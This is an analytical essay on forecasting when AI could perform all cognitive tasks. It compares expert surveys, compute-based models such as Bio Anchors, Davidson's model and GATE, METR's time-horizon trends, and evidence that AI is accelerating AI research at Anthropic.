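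When one group of people gave dates for both percentages, their date for the higher one was 25 years later. Between surveys, the percentage seems to make little difference to the date. Zhang and colleagues' date for 90% of tasks is within a year of the AI Impacts date for 100%, and 17 years later than Gruetzemacher and colleagues' date for 90%.

The choice of participants probably explains part of this. One of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' three conferences was devoted to human-level AI, and its participants gave earlier dates than those at the other two. Opinions also change over time. When Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 AI Impacts survey, their combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, although the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The comparison within one group is therefore the best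 evidence of how experts see the tail, and it implies that in 2018 they expected the last few per cent to take decades.

These dates are now mainly of historical interest. Participants in the 2024 AI Impacts survey expected AI to do every task by about the time that participants in the 2012 and 2013 surveys expected it to do most jobs.

Looser definitions also produce much earlier dates in recent polls. Cybernews, a technology news outlet, polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% thought such a system already existed, another 24% expected one within two years, and 19% expected one in three to five years, which puts the median answer between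 about 2029 and 2031. This was a small online poll, but a date earlier than 2042 isn't surprising, because a system can do a wide range of tasks and still be unable to do thousands of others.

### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, technologists and others. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the panel as a response to the lack of systematic evidence about what these groups believe. Panel members answer new questions every month. The institute also surveys superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions.

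*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported forecasts for an especially demanding kind of AGI, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming the panel would agree by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

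The 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 applies only if it is reached this century. The chance of that is 80%, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, some years after 2050. The overall chances are approximate because they combine medians from different questions.

A forecast of what a panel will say can differ from a forecast of AI itself. An expert might think that AI will meet the definition in 2040 but that most colleagues won't admit it until 2045. *Introducing LEAP* discusses a similar problem. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would choose a "rapid" scenario as the closest match to the state of AI in 2030. The average answer was 23%. The institute reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the report after a critic pointed out the difference.

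This panel's date is also evidence about the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations. Its definition requires AI to do every non-physical occupation, and to a higher standard than the AI Impacts question about tasks seems to suggest, yet its date is much closer to 2042 than to 2098. This fits the idea that physical work accounts for much of the gap, and also the idea that asking about truck drivers and surgeons first pushes people towards later dates. But the panel includes different people and answered in 2026 rather than 2024, so the comparison can't confirm either explanation.

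### Several tests in one system

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter and revise forecasts, lists particular tests to avoid having to decide whether AI can do "everything". A single system must pass all of them, so a developer can't combine one program that plays games with another that takes exams.

To count as "weakly general" AI, a system must pass a typed Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. It must also resolve ambiguous pronouns, score well on the mathematics section of an American college admissions exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The requirements for the "first general AI system" are harder and include a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, high marks across a wide range of academic subjects, difficult programming problems, and assembling a complicated model car from written instructions.

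In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. Sarma and colleagues note that such forecasts have fallen from about 50 years ahead to about five, even when they include robotics.

Each date depends on when AI passes the last test in the question, just as a date for the long tail would depend on the last task. But each question has only four tests, and a system could pass them all and still be unable to plan a family's summer or settle a dispute over a Victorian wall. The forecasts may also allow time for somebody to show that one system can pass all four, which is a delay in testing rather than in ability. They are best understood as dates for a broad, capable system, which could exist well before AI covers the tail.

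### Who is missing?

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. The participants had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have been publishing less at such venues. These staff are the most likely to have used unreleased models. Portfolio also reports that the heads of the leading companies expect far more progress than the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If their staff share this view, including more of them would make the survey's dates earlier. But the staff also have a financial interest in optimism, so the earlier dates wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

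The views of people who didn't reply are hard to know. Grace and colleagues found that most groups they could compare responded at similar rates, but they couldn't tell from this whether people with strong views on AI were more willing to answer. In a forum discussion of the 2023 results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one participant suggested that academics and junior employees might be more likely to respond, but argued that a 15% response rate didn't seriously undermine the conclusions. The mix of nationalities also matters, because researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected AI to do every task 11 years earlier than the rest did.

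Nearly everyone surveyed knows far more about AI than about the work it would have to do. A machine-learning researcher can judge how quickly models are improving, but may have little idea what a care worker, a patent clerk or a school administrator does. Grace and colleagues also point out that their participants are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The accuracy of earlier forecasts of particular milestones is therefore a better guide to the surveys' reliability than the participants' credentials.

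## How do forecasting models get from some tasks to all of them?

Surveys leave each respondent to guess how hard the last tasks will be. Several forecasting models turn that guess into a number. In these models, every task has its own requirement in effective compute (computation adjusted for the quality of the algorithms), and AI can do the task once a training run is large enough to meet it. Coverage on a given date then follows directly:

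coverage = share of tasks whose requirement is no more than the effective compute of the largest training run

Suppose five tasks need 10²⁶, 10²⁷, 10²⁸, 10²⁹ and 10³⁵ operations, and training runs start at 10²⁶ and grow tenfold each year. Coverage rises from 20% to 80% in three years, then takes another six years to reach 100%. Faster growth would shorten both periods by the same proportion, so how long the last task takes relative to the others depends only on how far apart their requirements are.

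### One requirement for everything

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, often called Bio Anchors, set a single requirement for the whole range of tasks, the computation needed to train AGI. According to *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Cotra began with a probability distribution for how much computation this would take with 2020 algorithms, including some probability that no amount would be enough. She then assumed that better algorithms would steadily lower the requirement, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets would allow larger training runs. In her model, AGI becomes possible when the largest run meets the requirement.

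Cotra based her estimates on comparisons with biology. According to *GATE* (2025), which presents a later model of AI and the economy, she estimated that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. Her central estimate for training a transformative AI system was about 3 × 10³⁶ operations, or three trillion times as many. *GATE* uses a plausible range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹, taken from her distribution. Part of the uncertainty is about how much more computation training requires when feedback is slow. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy estimates that training on month-long examples takes about 100,000 times as much computation as training on ten-second ones.

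A forecast that uses a single computation requirement for AGI doesn't show how much longer the long tail of tasks might take. If planning a child's summer needed a thousand times more computation than any other task, the forecast date for AGI would be later, but the forecast wouldn't show that AI could do everything else years earlier.

### Davidson's 10,000-fold gap

Davidson kept Cotra's distribution for the full requirement and added a requirement for AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. In his best-guess scenario, the 20% requirement is 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, and the full requirement is 10³⁶, or 10,000 times as many. He interpolates to estimate the requirements for percentages in between. The choice of 20% is fairly arbitrary, but he thought 5% might reflect a single success such as automated driving, and that at 50% AI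 could already be transforming the economy.

The gap could plausibly be anywhere from ten times to 100 million times, according to the Open Philanthropy report, which draws on evidence from several unrelated sources.

| Evidence | Size of gap it suggests |
|---|---|
| Even a training run 300 times larger than the biggest so far (about 10²⁷ operations) probably wouldn't reach 20% | less than a billion times |
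| GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2, and two more improvements that big might be enough | about 100,000 times |
| Extrapolated language models master some benchmarks with 10,000 times less computation than others | more than 10,000 times |
| People with 10% larger brains score about 5 IQ points higher on average | about 100 times |
| Some tasks may require training on month-long examples | more than 100,000 times |
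| Jobs are hard to automate in part | smaller than otherwise |

The brain estimate assumes that each 10% increase in size adds 5 IQ points. Growing tenfold takes about 24 such increases, which would add 120 points. Davidson thinks that would be enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. A model ten times larger needs roughly 100 times more training computation, so the gap would be a factor of 100. He calls the extrapolation heroic and points out that it treats intelligence as a single scale. People 120 IQ points apart on such a scale would differ in ability at every task, whereas an AI can be excellent at translation and very bad at copying an article into a publishing system. The evidence for a small gap therefore ignores the uneven abilities that create the tail.

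The benchmark evidence allows for uneven abilities, but only among tests that already existed for language models. Davidson expects real work to vary more.

He also argues that partial automation is hard because the tasks in a job depend on each other, and companies usually need decades to reorganise work so that a machine can do a fifth of it. An AI that could do that fifth without such reorganisation might need to be nearly as capable as one that could do the whole job. This is a good reason to think that 20% is harder than it looks. But it narrows the gap between 20% and 100% only by raising the capability needed for 20%, so it doesn't imply that AI will be able to do the last task any sooner.

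### How long would it take to cross the gap?

If progress in AI doesn't itself speed up research, the time needed to close the gap depends only on its size and on how fast effective compute grows. Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year from human investment alone, once companies could no longer devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. Growth can be much faster. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) cites an estimate that the computation used in leading systems doubles every six months, or quadruples every year. If algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, effective compute would grow 12-fold a year.

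| Gap between 20% and 100% | At 2.5 times a year | At 12 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 11 months |
| 10,000 times | 10 years | 3.7 years |
| 100 million times | 20 years | 7.4 years |

Davidson's own estimate, leaving out how AI would speed up research and the economy, is about eight years, because he expected growth to start faster and then slow down. Including that effect lowers the median to about three years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the online version, gives 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for AI that could do all cognitive work. The report's date is 2043, compared with Cotra's 2053.

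The size of the gap depends partly on the total requirement. If AGI needs only 100 times more computation than the largest run so far, no gap inside that distance can exceed 100 times. A lower requirement therefore brings AGI closer and also leaves less room for a tail. With a median requirement of 10³⁶ operations using 2020 algorithms, Davidson gives a 50% chance of going from 20% to 100% of tasks in under three years, and with 10³¹ he gives 70%. He finds it hard to get a wait of more than ten years unless the requirement is at least 10³⁸.

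### GATE's gap of nearly a million

The *GATE* model, from Epoch AI, covers all economically useful tasks, including physical ones. Coverage starts at 10% and stays there until effective compute reaches a threshold, S. It then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, C, and reaches 100% at the full requirement, T:

coverage = 10% + 90% × (log C − log S) / (log T − log S)

By default, T is Cotra's 3 × 10³⁶ and S is about 4 × 10³⁰, so T is nearly a million times S. The paper's text gives a slightly different setting from its table, which would make T about 400,000 times S. A training run of 10³³ operations would cover 47% of tasks. Crossing the whole gap would take about 15 years with growth of 2.5 times a year, or 5.5 years with growth of 12 times a year.

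To place the threshold, the researchers extrapolated growth in computation ten years ahead, citing studies that forecast AI would be able to automate a substantial amount of work within about a decade. The gap therefore runs from a guess about where automation takes off to Cotra's estimate of where it ends. The calculation includes no estimate of what it would take to learn a hard task. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is weak, and their recommended range is from about 20,000 times to over 400 million times.

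No one can check the order in which AI masters tasks in the model, either. Epoch AI writes in the model's documentation that tasks with higher requirements are "more complex" to learn, but that the model does not specify which tasks those are. The model would therefore fit whether AI mastered Victorian deeds before plumbing or after it.

*GATE* includes two features missing from the simple picture. First, an AI can make up for some missing training by computing for longer on each problem, which by default can substitute for up to a 300-fold increase in training. Second, harder tasks take more computation to run. The easiest need 10¹⁵ operations a year per worker replaced, a figure loosely based on software that reads printed characters, while the hardest need 10²⁴, a billion times more. An AI might therefore learn to do the last tasks some time before there is enough computing power for it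 to do them everywhere.

In its announcement of the model, Epoch AI reports that even under conservative assumptions, the world economy can consistently produce enough effective compute to automate most tasks. Automating most tasks is easier to forecast than automating all of them, because it depends much less on how much effective compute the last task requires.

### What if the tail never ends?

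If Davidson's interpolation follows a straight line like the one in *GATE*, there is no long tail in the usual sense. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points, so every percentage point, including the last, takes 12% more compute. If compute grows 2.5 times a year, each point takes about six and a half weeks, and going from 90% to 99% takes 14 months. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey, the researchers' median forecasts for 90% and 99% were 25 years apart.

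In a hypothetical alternative, AI also starts out able to do 20% of tasks, and each tenfold increase in effective compute halves the share it still can't do. That share falls from 80% to 40%, 20%, 10% and so on. The times assume that effective compute grows by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| Coverage | Straight line: extra compute | Time | Halving tail: extra compute | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3,200 times | 8.8 years | 1,000 times | 7.5 years |
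| 99% | 8,900 times | 9.9 years | 2.1 million times | 16 years |
| 99.9% | almost 10,000 times | 10 years | 4.4 billion times | 24 years |
| 100% | 10,000 times | 10 years | never | never |

With the halving tail, coverage is ahead of the straight line until both reach about 94%. A forecaster who watched AI go from 20% to 90% faster than Davidson's interpolation implied might conclude that full coverage would come early, but with the halving tail it would never come. Forecasters can't tell from the first 90% of tasks whether or when AI will cover the rest unless they already know the shape of the curve.

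Strictly, "never" applies only if the supply of tasks is endless. With O\*NET's 18,838 tasks, the halving tail would leave fewer than one after about 14 tenfold increases. That would take 35 years at growth of 2.5 times a year, or 13 years at 12 times. But growth may not continue that long. *GATE* cites work by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs beyond 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations.

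Korinek and Suh formalize the same contrast in a paper about wages. They rank tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure by the computation a machine needs to perform the task. In their model, AI can do every task below an automation frontier, which moves up the ranking at a constant percentage rate.

In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, task complexity has no upper limit and follows a Pareto distribution, so the share of tasks above the frontier falls by a constant percentage each year. The halving tail is one case of this, in which the remaining share falls by about 24% a year if compute grows 2.5 times a year. Korinek and Suh use a much slower rate of 1% a year and start with about 61% of tasks automated by existing technology. At that rate, automation would reach 90% of tasks in about 137 years and 99% in about 367.

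In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, complexity has a maximum, and coverage rises linearly with the logarithm of the frontier, as in *GATE*. All tasks are automated after 20 years in one scenario and five in the other. Korinek and Suh chose these timelines, rather than deriving them from the model, to match a 2023 statement by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. A fourth scenario mixes the two shapes, so AI quickly automates a large group of tasks but an endless tail remains.

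A maximum seems more realistic for tasks that people can do, because human brains perform a finite amount of computation. The endless tail makes more sense as a description of what society permits AI to do; Korinek and Suh mention the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. But a maximum is reassuring only if it is near, because over 20 years a finite tail that ends after 14 tenfold increases looks much the same as an endless one.

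### Objections to Davidson's model

Some tasks may need a new idea, not more computation. If long-term memory requires a new design, for instance, measuring progress in effective compute treats the lack of that design as a lack of computation. Davidson's assumption that enough computation would have been sufficient in 2020 is less extreme than it sounds, because it allows the experts of 2020 two to five years to experiment with the extra computation before designing their training run, and they might well have found the new design in that time. But nobody can test the assumption, and *GATE* concedes that a single measure of effective compute can't separate improvements that reduce the computation needed for existing abilities from those that create new ones.

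Computation also can't replace examples that don't exist. Davidson's model doesn't separately include data or realistic environments in which AI can practise, which he lists as a limitation. He treats scarce data as a reason the gap might be large, so his figure of 10,000 partly allows for it. That works if more computation lets AI learn from fewer examples, but not if the information it needs, such as a family's preferences, was never recorded.

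Economists may object that Davidson's fixed list of tasks leaves out any work invented since 2020. Korinek and Suh divide work into "atomistic" tasks much smaller than O\*NET's, such as recalling a theory or recognising confusion on a student's face, and argue that new jobs only recombine them. For example, writing prompts for AI was a new job, but it consisted of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. However, AI that can do nearly all of the small tasks may still be unable to complete many large ones. If AI could do 99% of atomistic tasks and each O\*NET task combined 100 of them at random, AI could complete only about 37% of the O\*NET tasks.

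The model also leaves out sudden advances, because AI improves smoothly in it. Davidson adjusted the results by eye to allow for sudden jumps near AGI and for delays in training and deployment. His median for going from 20% to 100% stayed at three years, but the range widened. He gives a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years, compared with 12.5 years in the model.

People who accept the whole framework can still disagree widely about its inputs. A commenter on Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) thought AGI would need about 10²⁹ operations with 2020 algorithms, ten million times fewer than Davidson's median. At growth of 2.5 times a year, that difference alone shifts the forecast by almost 18 years.

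### Ordering tasks by how long they take people

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, proposed measuring tasks by how long they take people, since that can be timed and the computation a task requires can't be looked up. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* defines a "*t*-AGI" as a system that beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* and the AI has no time limit. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI would diagnose patients and sit exams, and a one-day AGI would negotiate business deals. A one-month AGI could found a startup, and a one-year AGI would beat people at "basically everything".

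Ngo expects longer tasks to be harder because feedback is slow, examples are scarce, and a model moves further from anything it saw in training as a task goes on. He thinks that almost all projects longer than a year can be split into parts that don't require an understanding of the whole. Second Thoughts denies that Scalyr could be split this way.

In early 2023, Ngo thought AI was roughly a one-second AGI and close to a one-minute AGI. In the comments, he guessed that the time would grow tenfold every year and a half, though he said he could easily be persuaded to double or halve that period. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.2 million seconds, or nearly seven tenfold increases from one second. His guess implies a one-year AGI in about 2033, or about 2028 if the period is halved and 2044 if it is doubled.

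This framework puts a month of a founder's work and a month of a book reviewer's work at the same point on the scale. One commenter, who had helped design a new kind of lidar (a laser-based distance sensor), objected that the content of the month matters more than its length. He expected AI to be able to summarise a 10,000-page book fairly soon. But he had spent a month or two inventing concepts for a device unlike anything on the internet, and he thought language models could never do that without new algorithms. Ngo agreed that AI wouldn't become able to do all month-long tasks at once, but expected the gaps between them to be shorter than people would otherwise think. He also thought AI would take much longer to match a summary that an expert had spent a month on, because the expert would develop new concepts about the book too.

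The commenter has a good point about the long tail, because Ngo's definition requires an AI to do only "most" tasks at each length. A one-year AGI could still fail at thousands of five-minute tasks. Going from "most tasks" to "basically everything" requires an additional assumption, which can't be justified by how long tasks take humans.

Forecasts that extend METR's time horizon start from measurements but face the same problem. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours implies a 50% horizon at or beyond 16 hours, the limit of what METR can reliably measure. Nobody can therefore tell from the current tasks whether the trend is continuing.

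If it does continue, here is how long AI would take, counting from early 2026, to reach tasks that take a person one working year. The last row is especially uncertain because it uses METR's average slope to estimate the starting horizon at 99% success.

| Required success rate | Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 7 | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
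| 80% | 4 hours | 9 | 3 years | 5.2 years |
| 99% | about 5 minutes | 14.6 | 4.9 years | 8.5 years |

These are dates for year-long software tasks like METR's. To turn them into dates for all cognitive tasks, a forecaster has to assume that other kinds of work either have similar horizons or lag software by a fixed amount of time. METR's comparison of fields supports a fixed lag for operating a computer by sight but not for self-driving. Forecasters have no measured horizon to extrapolate for tasks without a benchmark, such as planning a child's summer.

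### Can trends say anything about tasks AI can't do?

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that trends are useful for tasks AI already does at least passably and misleading for the rest. In 2016, the researcher Andrew Ng published a list of AI's important abilities that didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. In 2013, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Shortly afterward, neural networks made such rules unnecessary for many tasks. In both cases, people assumed future AI would be a better version of what they already had.

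Erdil finds the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu started with the 20% of work, measured by wages, that language models seemed able to affect, and assumed that automating 23% of it would be worth the cost. That leaves 4.6% of work, and a productivity gain of roughly 18% on those tasks raises output by about 0.8% on Erdil's rounding. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for a better language model. But it leaves out the value of any task that AI learns to do during the decade, which are the only tasks that matter in a forecast about the tail.

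These examples are persuasive, but Erdil chose them knowing how they turned out, and several were opinions about what computers are good for rather than measured trends. Measured trends have sometimes predicted progress on tasks that AI was still failing. In the Korean reasoning tests, for example, researchers fitted a trend to models that solved hardly any complete problems, and it correctly predicted how larger models would do on the intermediate steps. The claim seems right for tasks where researchers can't measure any partial success, but too strong otherwise.

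For tasks that trends don't cover, Erdil returns to his argument that developers lack the brain's learning algorithm, not its computing power. Evolution found that algorithm using at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and AI developers had used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ in total by early 2025. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between those totals and 10⁴⁵ on a logarithmic scale. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of the remaining 15 to 19 tenfold steps, giving a 16% to 20% chance of reaching the required amount by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can compensate for a worse algorithm with more computation.

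This avoids assuming that future AI will resemble present AI, but the result depends almost entirely on spreading the probability evenly over a huge range. It also gives one date for matching the brain at everything, as Cotra's model did, so it can't show whether a few tasks will take much longer to automate. Erdil concludes that people who extrapolate will dramatically underestimate progress. But his argument supports greater uncertainty in both directions, since a task with no trend could be automated later than expected as easily as earlier. In the same year, he estimated that the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away.

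## Would AI that automates AI research close the remaining gap quickly?

Forecasts of full coverage depend on how fast AI improves, and until recently people did nearly all the work of improving it. If AI takes over much of that work, decades of progress could happen in a few years. In Davidson's model, AI's help with research and the economy more than halves the time it takes to go from covering 20% of tasks to covering 100%.

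In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published the best-known version of the argument, a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, an AI company uses its models to speed up its own research, so each model helps to build a better one sooner, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI is superintelligent by the end of 2027 in the scenario's darker ending.

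The argument has four steps, and the evidence gets thinner towards the end.

| Step | How the AI Futures Project handles it |
|---|---|
| AI takes over the programming in AI research | Extends measured trends |
| AI learns to judge which research is worth doing | Extends a trend that nobody measures directly |
| Research speeds up, so AI improves faster | Calculates the effect in a model |
| Faster improvement brings all other cognitive tasks within reach | Mostly assumes it |

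### How the AI Futures Model works

The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is the superhuman AI researcher, which exists roughly when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

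An AI could reach either of the first two milestones without being able to do every task involved. If it did 95% of the programming 50 times faster than people and always failed at the rest, a company might well keep it and plan around its failures. Even AI research could still have a tail of tasks that AI can't do after a superhuman AI researcher exists.

The model must estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. It originally did this by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Forecasters also disagree about how much the trend will accelerate. An August 2026 update added two other anchors for the estimate: AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies.

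Coding uplift is the authors' favourite. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

time to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. Other plausible inputs to the same formula give very different dates.

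| Present uplift | Doubling time | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

The uplift of 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The 1.04 is the low end of the range of 1.04 to 1.2 found in a METR study. That study probably underestimated the benefit, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In May, METR (2026) recommended that Anthropic change the framing of its surveys, question more people and offer finer-grained answer options. Anthropic also measures how much code its engineers merge, which is more objective but not much better. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

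Faster coding speeds up only part of AI research. If a project spends half its time on programming and half on running experiments and deciding what to try next, instant programming would only double its speed. The model's second step therefore depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Experiments use scarce chips, and a researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments. The model combines coding labour, computing power for experiments and research taste to calculate how fast algorithms improve. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which improves the AI's coding and taste.

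In August, the authors also took into account that a company has to train a new model before it benefits from better algorithms, which made extremely fast takeoffs less likely. All three anchors gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, but the authors' overall forecasts differed widely. Those overall forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
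|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These three people built the model together and had the same evidence, yet their dates for a 90% chance differ by 40 years. The anchors give the same central date, but they evidently don't determine how long the work could take if something goes wrong.

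### Is AI already speeding up research?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the estimate covers only well-specified tasks. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, where they saw internal data on training and the scores of unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews.

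The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores for the company's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

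The philosopher Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, for a different reason. According to Rodriguez, Ord argued that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Without that jump, the slope is much less steep. This is a good objection to the published graph, but the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the graph wasn't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted.

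METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Its staff are confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. The timing also fits AI as the explanation, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. But METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, and progress can certainly speed up without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which human researchers could develop on their own.

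Money is another possible cause. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think much of the acceleration probably comes from companies putting in more money and other resources, though they don't settle how much AI contributed. Their analysis doesn't directly contradict METR, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without scaling up its training runs any faster. But if extra spending explains most of the acceleration, METR's 80% is much too high.

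Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes would show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but the 80% is still the judgement of a few people who have seen the data. METR concedes that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure how to interpret it.

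Anthropic's assessments changed considerably during the autumn. Its safety policy sets a threshold that is met when two years of normal progress happen in one year and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces most of the statements below, and the September figure comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi). A system card is a company's report on its tests of a model.

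| Published in 2026 | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Faster, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 times as fast |
| 5 November | METR's assessment, for October | About twice as fast |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model hasn't met the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain |
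| 10 November | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Part of the change comes from including newer models. The public August report also made the acceleration look smaller than the private version did. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR also uses a baseline that is easier to double, the average pace over 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace the company reached without much help from AI.

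By November, then, Anthropic expected a doubling and METR thought one had probably happened, but neither had shown the public that AI caused it.

### Why the forecasts moved to 2027

Five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

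They infer from METR's report that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast. This is roughly the result if the overall pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. With the same 80%, an overall pace of 1.3 would imply a factor of 1.24, and a pace of 3 would imply 2.6. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who made a large update towards shorter timelines, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so the low end of METR's range wouldn't have surprised him.

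Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. If half of normal progress comes from larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up, the other half, from better algorithms, would have to go 2.4 times as fast. If algorithmic progress also speeds up only with the square root of labour, because experiments need chips, AI would have to make researchers 5.8 times as productive.

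Reports from inside the companies fall above and below that figure. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These answers came from informal Slack polls, and METR treats them as very weak evidence. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team did equally well with 60% of its people, the agents would be making each person about 1.7 times as productive.

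Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new evidence into dates.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
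| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own uplift | mid-2028 |

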